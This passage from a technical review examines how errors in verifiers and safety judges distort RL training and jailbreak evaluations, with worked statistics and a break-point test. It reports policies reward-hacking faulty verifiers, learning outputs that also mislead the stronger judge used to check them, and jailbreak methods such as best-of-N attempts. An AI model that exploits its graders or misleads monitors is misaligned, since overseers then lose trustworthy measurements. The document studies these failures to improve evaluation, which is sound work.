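The verifier ranks the first three checkpoints correctly, but Kendall's tau over all five is 0.2. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest observed score loses 20 points of true accuracy.

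Real runs show the same split. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The policy trained with this judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, before its last checkpoint. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Reward and true score can diverge early or late in training. Gupta and Joshi report that the two diverged near step 450 when Huang and colleagues trained with a fine-tuned judge. With a deterministic logic checker tested by Helff and colleagues (2026), they diverged at about step 250. When Li, Wu and Liu (2026) trained against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly within about 170 steps and onto a single kind of degenerate answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues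 (2026) planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

### What to monitor

The most useful safeguard is to score each checkpoint with a second, trusted grader that supplies no rewards. The developer can then choose the checkpoint by this score. If every checkpoint answers the same 200 questions, and exactly one of two checkpoints is right on 17.5% of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3 points. A fall of 6 points would therefore be distinguishable from noise, but a fall of 2 would not. The final report should use new questions, because the best score among many checkpoints is partly luck. Exploitation can start within 100 steps, so checking every 50 steps or so is much safer than checking only at the end.

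A steadily growing gap between the training reward and the trusted score is a warning sign, though a gap alone isn't alarming, as Zhang's leaky tests showed. If the gap keeps growing, the developer should label a random sample of the policy's latest outputs and estimate the verifier's error rates again. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring these rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training in any case.

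Several other signals cost almost nothing to record:

- the share of questions on which all answers get the same reward, which approaches 100% once a trigger works every time;
- any word, format or length that spreads quickly among rewarded answers;
- accuracy over several attempts as well as one, because wrong labels can lower the first while the second improves.

Gupta and Joshi advise against using entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training.

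The second score can also fail if it comes from a model judge. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write outputs that also misled the stronger judge used to check them. At least part of the trusted score should therefore come from people, or from a program that can determine the correct answer.

Trusted checks can also supply some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifiers with a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier on every tenth step, training runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. The programming-language trigger had caused a collapse, and the same schedule slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Preventing it took a trusted check on every second step. That trigger therefore requires trusted checks on somewhere between 10%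 and 50% of steps, and another trigger might need more or less.

Which problems get trusted labels can also matter. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which a policy learned from its own majority answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

In most of the runs with alternating verifiers, the policy kept using the trigger because it learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so nearly all the learning came from the steps that used the trusted verifier. The faulty verifier also cannot be used to evaluate the finished policy, since it would mark every answer correct.

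## Deciding whether a safety conclusion survives the grader's errors

A safety evaluation usually leads to a decision, such as which of two models to deploy, whether to keep a safeguard or whether a model meets a limit. Below, "positive" means "harmful", so a false positive is a harmless response that the grader marked as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful response that it missed.

### Three claims with different tolerances

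Suppose model A responds harmfully to 1% of a set of adversarial prompts and model B to 4%. B could be a rival, or it could be A without a new safeguard. The grader misses 10% of harmful responses. The table shows the FPR at which each of three claims fails, on a test long enough to ignore luck:

| Claim | Same FPR for both models | FPR for A, if it is 2% for B |
|---|---|---|
| A is safer than B | 90% | 4.7% |
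| The safeguard at least halved the rate | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| A's rate is under 2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The claim about the models' order holds under almost any error that the models share, but it fails if the grader's false alarm rate is 2.7 points higher on A than on the other model. The claim about a limit involves only one model, so the grader's errors can't cancel out in a comparison.

A claim that a safeguard helped also rests on a comparison, and the safeguard may change how the model writes and therefore how often the grader errs. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that judges raise more false alarms on models with "circuit breakers", a defence that can make a model produce garbled text when a request is unsafe. A team using such a judge would underestimate how well the defence works.

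Fixing a grader can also make error rates unequal if the evaluator rescores only some of the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected the model's scores on BrowseComp, a web-search test, after a better detector found more answers reached in unintended ways. The best single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%, and the multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The multi-agent score still leads by about 8 points. But Anthropic rechecked only the best of the single-agent configurations, so a close comparison among those would mix scores from two detectors.

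### Why rare harm is hardest to measure

If a grader has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10%, two models that produce harmful responses at true rates of 0.2% and 0.8% will have observed rates of about 2.2% and 2.7%. The fourfold difference between them shrinks to a factor of about 1.2, and only 8% of the first model's flagged responses are actually harmful.

The last column below gives the number of separate prompts per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

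| FPR | FNR | Observed rates | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.20% and 0.80% | 2,200 |
| 2% | 10% | 2.18% and 2.70% | 13,400 |
| 2% | 0% | 2.20% and 2.78% | 11,000 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 0.38% and 0.92% | 3,500 |

Eliminating the misses saves less than a fifth of the prompts, while cutting the false alarms to a tenth saves almost three-quarters. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the reason as a formula for rare violations:

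relative error of the observed rate ≈ FPR / true rate − (FNR + FPR)

At a true rate of 0.2%, the relative error is 10 − 0.12, or 9.88, so the observed rate is about eleven times the true one. According to the paper, false alarms in content moderation rarely involve innocent material. Experts usually find that the flagged content is close to the policy line, so a rise in the observed rate can still reflect a real problem.

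The same arithmetic affects monitoring after release. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes MagicSchool, an education company that runs 21 automated evaluators. Real failures there became so rare that, even at an FPR of 1%, false alarms outnumbered them and overwhelmed the analysts. For critical cases, the company uses a panel of judges and stops as soon as one passes the response. This reduces false alarms but can miss more real failures, so the company also checks its evaluators against a set of severe failures.

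Subtracting the expected false alarms works poorly for rare harm. With 1,000 labelled harmless responses, the margin of error on an FPR of 2% is about 0.9 points, which is more than the difference between the two models. Labelling every flagged response works better. If the first model answers 10,000 prompts, the grader flags about 218 responses, and labelling them removes all the false alarms. On average, only two harmful responses go unflagged.

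Even a perfect grader needs many responses when harm is very rare. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a sample of 1,024 responses has a 3% chance of containing a failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates rates of a few in 100,000 from one batch of that size by sampling where failures are more common and converting the result back. Its coding tasks have executable tests, but with a fallible judge, a conversion that reweights the outputs would also carry over the judge's false alarms.

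Evaluators can also choose prompts that cause more failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports that recent models are nearly perfect on a standard set of disallowed requests. That set no longer shows small changes in safety, so OpenAI created a harder one to replace it. Harder prompts also make the result less sensitive to false alarms, because a larger share of the flagged responses are real failures.

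### One success in many attempts

Many attacks try a prompt repeatedly and count it as broken if any attempt succeeds. Suppose the model never responds harmfully and the grader has an FPR of 1%. The chance of at least one false alarm in k independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^k

This is 63% for 100 attempts and 98% for 392. If false alarms instead depend mostly on the prompt, the same few prompts will trigger them repeatedly and the inflation will be smaller.

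Repeated attempts also change what a success rate means, even with a perfect grader. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which an attack called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89 and an older one, GCG, had 0.31. The Generation Exploitation figure came from 392 responses per prompt, with a scoring model picking the most promising, while the GCG figure came from a single response. A prompt that really works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Nobody could tell this prompt from a harmless one with a 1% false alarm rate by looking only at the final score.

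As a baseline, Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature, and counted a request as a success if any response succeeded. The success rate was 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 0.88 on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies' judges differed, so the 5-point difference means little, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6 and may be no better than repeating the unmodified request.

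Beyer and colleagues recommend separating single-attempt from many-attempt results and checking the successes by hand. This can take little work, since one confirmed harmful response shows that a prompt worked. But if a flagged response is a false alarm, the evaluator has to check the next one flagged for that prompt, because a later attempt may have succeeded.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

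Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. A best-of-392 rate and a single-attempt rate, for example, do not meet this condition. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each observed rate is a good measure of its underlying quantity.

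Their example of a failure of the second condition has two systems that both respond harmfully half the time. The judge is right on 80% of each system's responses, yet the observed rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The published figures imply these error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
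| J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Observed attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Accuracy and J are the same for both systems, so neither metric would reveal the problem. Claude 2.1 may be a real case. It had a distinctive safe response that two judges often marked harmful, but the researchers rarely saw such false alarms with other models.

The prompts can also undermine validity, because even a grader that detects compliance perfectly will overstate harm if some of the requests are harmless. One of the 160 "harmful" requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy and that answering seven would be borderline.

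Beyer and colleagues show how judge errors affected a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Reading the results off a chart, they estimate that automated grading gave rates of harmful responses of 12.5% for o1 and 21.1% for Sonnet, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human checks gave 8% and 10%, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.38).

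The result was more fragile than its p-value suggests. The observed gap was 8.6 points, and about 5.8 would have been enough for significance, so the significance would be spurious if the judge penalised Sonnet by just 2.8 points more than o1. According to the human labels, the extra penalty was 6.6 points. Both the judge and the human labels put o1 ahead, but the lead is significant only under the judge's verdicts.

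In a larger study, Beyer and colleagues applied two popular judges to 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 24 points depending on the model and up to 25 depending on the attack. One judge's stricter definition of success would explain a constant difference, but not one that varies this much. Without human labels, the study cannot show which judge treats the models more evenly.

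Some papers do measure their judge's errors but draw too general a conclusion. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), the judge had an FPR of 8.9% and an FNR of 7.9%, and counted 233 successes where people counted 240. The paper infers that its attack success rates are slight underestimates. That holds near the sample's true rate of 64%, but false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of 53%, and below that the judge overestimates. A model with a true rate of 10% would be scored at 17%.

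*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) similarly calls its attack success rates conservative lower bounds, citing an FPR of 3.7% and an FNR of 9.6%. Those figures are the errors divided by all 270 labelled responses. Dividing false positives by actual negatives and false negatives by actual positives gives about 13% for both. At those error rates, the judge underestimates attack success only when the true rate is above roughly 50%. It overestimates attack success for the safest models, so their reported rates are not lower bounds.

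The split-image paper's comparisons between attacks are more likely to survive the judge's errors, because the margins are 21 to 34 points. If two attacks were equally effective, errors alone would have to raise one's measured success rate 21 points above the other's to produce even the smallest of these margins. The judge made only 31 errors on 375 labelled responses, so its errors would have to be heavily concentrated in particular attacks.

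### Judges at chance on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most pessimistic audit of judges in red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. People labelled responses from four open models under five attacks. On a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each model and attack, four widely used safety judges were barely better than guessing. The three overall accuracies legible in its results are 51%, 54% and 59%, which correspond to a J between 0.02 and 0.18. Changing the decision threshold helped little, and the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

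The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the data and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when only 22% of the labelled responses were harmful.

More importantly, people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore excludes plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and its only harmless responses are ones StrongREJECT misclassified. Suppose 1,000 responses include 900 plain refusals, 50 harmless but confusing responses and 50 harmful ones. A judge that recognises every refusal and guesses on the other 100 is right 50% of the time on those 100 but 95% of the time overall, with an FPR of 2.6%. The audit therefore doesn't establish that judges are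 at chance on ordinary test outputs. It also can't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

However, only flagged responses count as successes, so the audit is relevant to attacks that make many attempts. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and therefore collects confusing responses. On Gemma-3-1B, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

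This reordering shows that the original order was unreliable, but the corrected order is uncertain too. Multiplying by precision ignores harmful responses that the grader missed. It also overcorrects when an attack produces several flagged responses to a prompt, since only one of them needs to be harmful for the attack to succeed. Some combinations of model and attack had as few as 105 labels, so the precision estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

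Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found much better performance on a set of 330 responses, which also excluded refusals and included 73 successful jailbreaks. Five of the six evaluators used the same language model and differed only in their instructions and procedure. JADES, which splits a harmful request into parts and scores each, had an accuracy of 95.2% and an FPR of 3.9%. The evaluator from JailbreakBench, which asks for one overall verdict, had an accuracy of 85.5%, not far above the 78% that an evaluator would get by never flagging anything. Only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful jailbreaks, and its FPR, calculated from the published figures, was about 12%.

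Mu's data came from one target model, GPT-4o mini, and from the team that proposed one of the six evaluators. The responses had not been selected for fooling a judge, which probably explains much of the difference from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Together, the two results suggest that a structured judge can do well on typical jailbreak responses but poorly on those selected by a long search.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the possibility of shared judge errors in a developer's own assessment, where the evaluators mostly belong to the same family as the model under test. It claims only that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

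### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreaks. A group of language-model judges marked 11.08% of responses to the plain prompts and 18.65% of responses to the jailbreak prompts as unsafe. On labelled responses, the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and falsely flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, which gives a J of 0.46.

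These error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark. When J is positive, the expected observed rate is at least the FPR, but both observed rates are far below the FPR of 37.9%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 11.08% would give an impossible true rate of −59%. The labelled set consists of 859 responses to jailbreak prompts, which were probably harder for the judges to grade than most.

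Maple and colleagues accept that the absolute rates are imprecise, but they consider the evaluator "sufficiently stable to support relative grading". Each grade is based on the ratio of a model's unsafe rate to that of a reference model. A ratio of at most 0.5 is "Very Good", one between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair" and anything higher is "Poor". They say that using a common reference cancels part of the shared error, but concede that errors may differ between models and not cancel.

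Shared errors do not cancel in a ratio. Suppose the FPR is 10%, the FNR is 16.4% and the reference model's true rate is 10%:

| Model's true rate | True ratio and grade | Observed ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4, Very Good | 0.75, Good |
| 10% | 1.0, Good | 1.0, Good |
| 40% | 4.0, Poor | 2.3, Fair |

False alarms pull every grade towards "Good". The ranking doesn't change, but the best models are graded too low and the worst too high.

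Errors that differ between models can also change the order. Suppose two models have true rates of 15% and 20%, and J is 0.46, as measured on the benchmark. By the reversal condition, the order changes once the judges' errors favour the worse model by 2.3 points, which would happen if the FPR were 2.7 points higher on the safer model's responses. The 859 labels cover 12 models, or about 72 each. Even if all 72 responses were harmless, the margin of error on the difference in FPR between two models would be about 16 points, roughly six times the difference that reverses the order.

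There are too few labels to show that close grades are reliable, but larger differences are more reliable. Under attack, the three small models became about 21 points less safe on average, while the five large ones hardly changed. A 16-point difference in false positive rate would account for at most 16 of those 21 points. Maple and colleagues still call this finding preliminary because they tested so few models.

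The benchmark's headline result is that attacks raised the unsafe rate by 7.57 points, but this figure depends on the grader's error rates, which also differ between plain and jailbreak prompts. If the true rate had not changed, an FPR about 8 points higher on jailbreak responses would have produced the whole increase. A difference of that size is possible, because Maple and colleagues report that jailbreak responses are harder to judge, and their labelled set contains no responses to plain prompts. Other studies with human labels show that attacks often work, but the benchmark's scores are not enough to show how much harm the attacks added. The next version is to use a larger labelled set and a new evaluator.

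### Claims about a limit

*Noisy but Valid* provides a test for claims that a harmful rate is under a limit L. It first puts the limit into the formula for the observed score:

L′ = FPR + J × L

It then subtracts a margin for luck in the test and in the calibration set. With n graded responses, and a calibration set of m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones, the model passes if its observed rate is below

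L′ − 1.645 × √[ L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ]

With the factor 1.645, a model whose true rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. Suppose the grader has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 10%, and there are 5,000 graded responses and 500 labelled ones, 50 of them harmful. For a limit of 5%, L′ is 6.4% and the model passes if its observed rate is below 5.2%. A model with a true rate of 3.6% would pass about half the time.

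For a limit of 0.5%, the same formula requires an observed rate below 1.3%. A completely harmless model would have an observed rate of about 2%, all of it false alarms, and would almost certainly fail. To give that model an even chance of passing, the evaluator would need about 8,000 labelled harmless responses. Without a grader, finding no harm in 600 randomly chosen responses would be enough to support the claim that the harm rate is below 0.5%.

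A high bar creates the opposite problem, because the grader's misses can hide a jailbreak that works. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) searched for "universal" jailbreaks, defined as working on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks. The grader had an FPR of 2.3% and an FNR of 23.6% overall. In biology, the FNR was 33%, with no false positives among 20 harmless responses. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score 67% on average and reach the bar less than a tenth of the time. In cyber, where the FNR was 11%, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 85% to score 75% on average. Finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber.

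The 33% may not apply to the strongest jailbreaks. For the two weaker models, the researchers labelled about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses and did not weight the counts to match how often the grader flags responses. Across all fields, 28% of these models' unflagged responses were successful jailbreaks. If the grader flagged only 20% of all their responses, the overall FNR would be about 54% instead of 24%. The FNR would be lower for a jailbreak whose responses the grader usually flags. Ten biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 did reach the bar.

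The two parts of the leaderboard's main result tolerate different amounts of grader error. A random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. False alarms could hardly explain these, since the FPR would have to be near 75% for a set of harmless responses to count as a universal jailbreak. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result depends on the grader's unknown FNR for those models. The audit covered their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but it couldn't measure the FNR for them either, because after a second review none of the 200 labelled responses was a successful jailbreak.

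Timm and colleagues compared the grader's error rates across models and argue that they show no effect on the ranking, but they could compare false negative rates only between Grok and Gemini. If one of their 1,500 attacks always worked, a random audit of 100 responses would have about a 6% chance of including a response to that attack. The evidence supports saying that Grok and Gemini are easier to jailbreak with these attacks. For the other two models, it supports saying that this grader found no successful attacks, which is close to the researchers' own warning that the result doesn't guarantee security.

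### The break-point test

An evaluator can test any of these claims in five steps:

1. State the claim, including the models, the prompts, the number of attempts per prompt and the size of any difference or limit.
2. Label a sample of each model's responses and calculate bounds on the grader's errors for each model. When harm is rare, label every flagged response and a random sample of the unflagged ones, without showing the grader's verdicts.
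3. Find the break point, the smallest error that would make the claim false.
4. Compare the break point with the worst error that the labels allow, and leave room for luck in the choice of prompts.
5. Assert the claim if the worst plausible error is below the break point. Otherwise weaken it until it passes, or withhold it.

Suppose models A and B each give one response to the same 2,000 adversarial prompts. The grader flags 60 of A's responses and 110 of B's. The evaluator labels all 170, plus 400 unflagged responses from each model:

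| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 110 |
| Harmful among the flagged | 22 | 64 |
| False alarms | 38 (FPR 1.9%) | 46 (FPR 2.4%) |
| Harmful among 400 unflagged | 0 | 1 |

False alarms alone could have explained B's higher count if its FPR had been about 2.5 points above A's. The difference is only 0.5 points, and labelling the flagged responses removes this source of error anyway.

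Finding no harm in 400 of A's unflagged responses puts an upper limit of about 3/400, or 0.75%, on the harmful share of all 1,940, so the grader may have missed up to 15 harmful responses. The grader's FNR on A could therefore be as high as 41%, but A still gave only between 22 and 37 harmful responses, compared with at least 65 for B.

| Claim | Break point: misses for A | Misses the labels allow | Decision |
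|---|---|---|---|
| A is safer than B | 43 | up to 15 | assert |
| A's rate is under 1.5% | 8 | up to 15 | weaken to "under 2.5%" |
| A's rate is less than half of B's | 11 | up to 15 | withhold |

The first claim also holds after allowing for chance in the choice of prompts. Even with 37 harmful responses for A and 65 for B, the gap is 2.8 standard errors. For the second claim, 37 in 2,000 is 1.85%, and allowing for chance in the choice of prompts raises the upper limit to about 2.4%.

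The third claim may well be true, since the confirmed counts are 22 and 64. But 15 misses would make it false. If the evaluator labelled another 200 of A's unflagged responses and found no harm, the upper limit on misses would drop to about 10, and the claim would hold for these 2,000 prompts. Showing that it also holds for new prompts would require a longer test.
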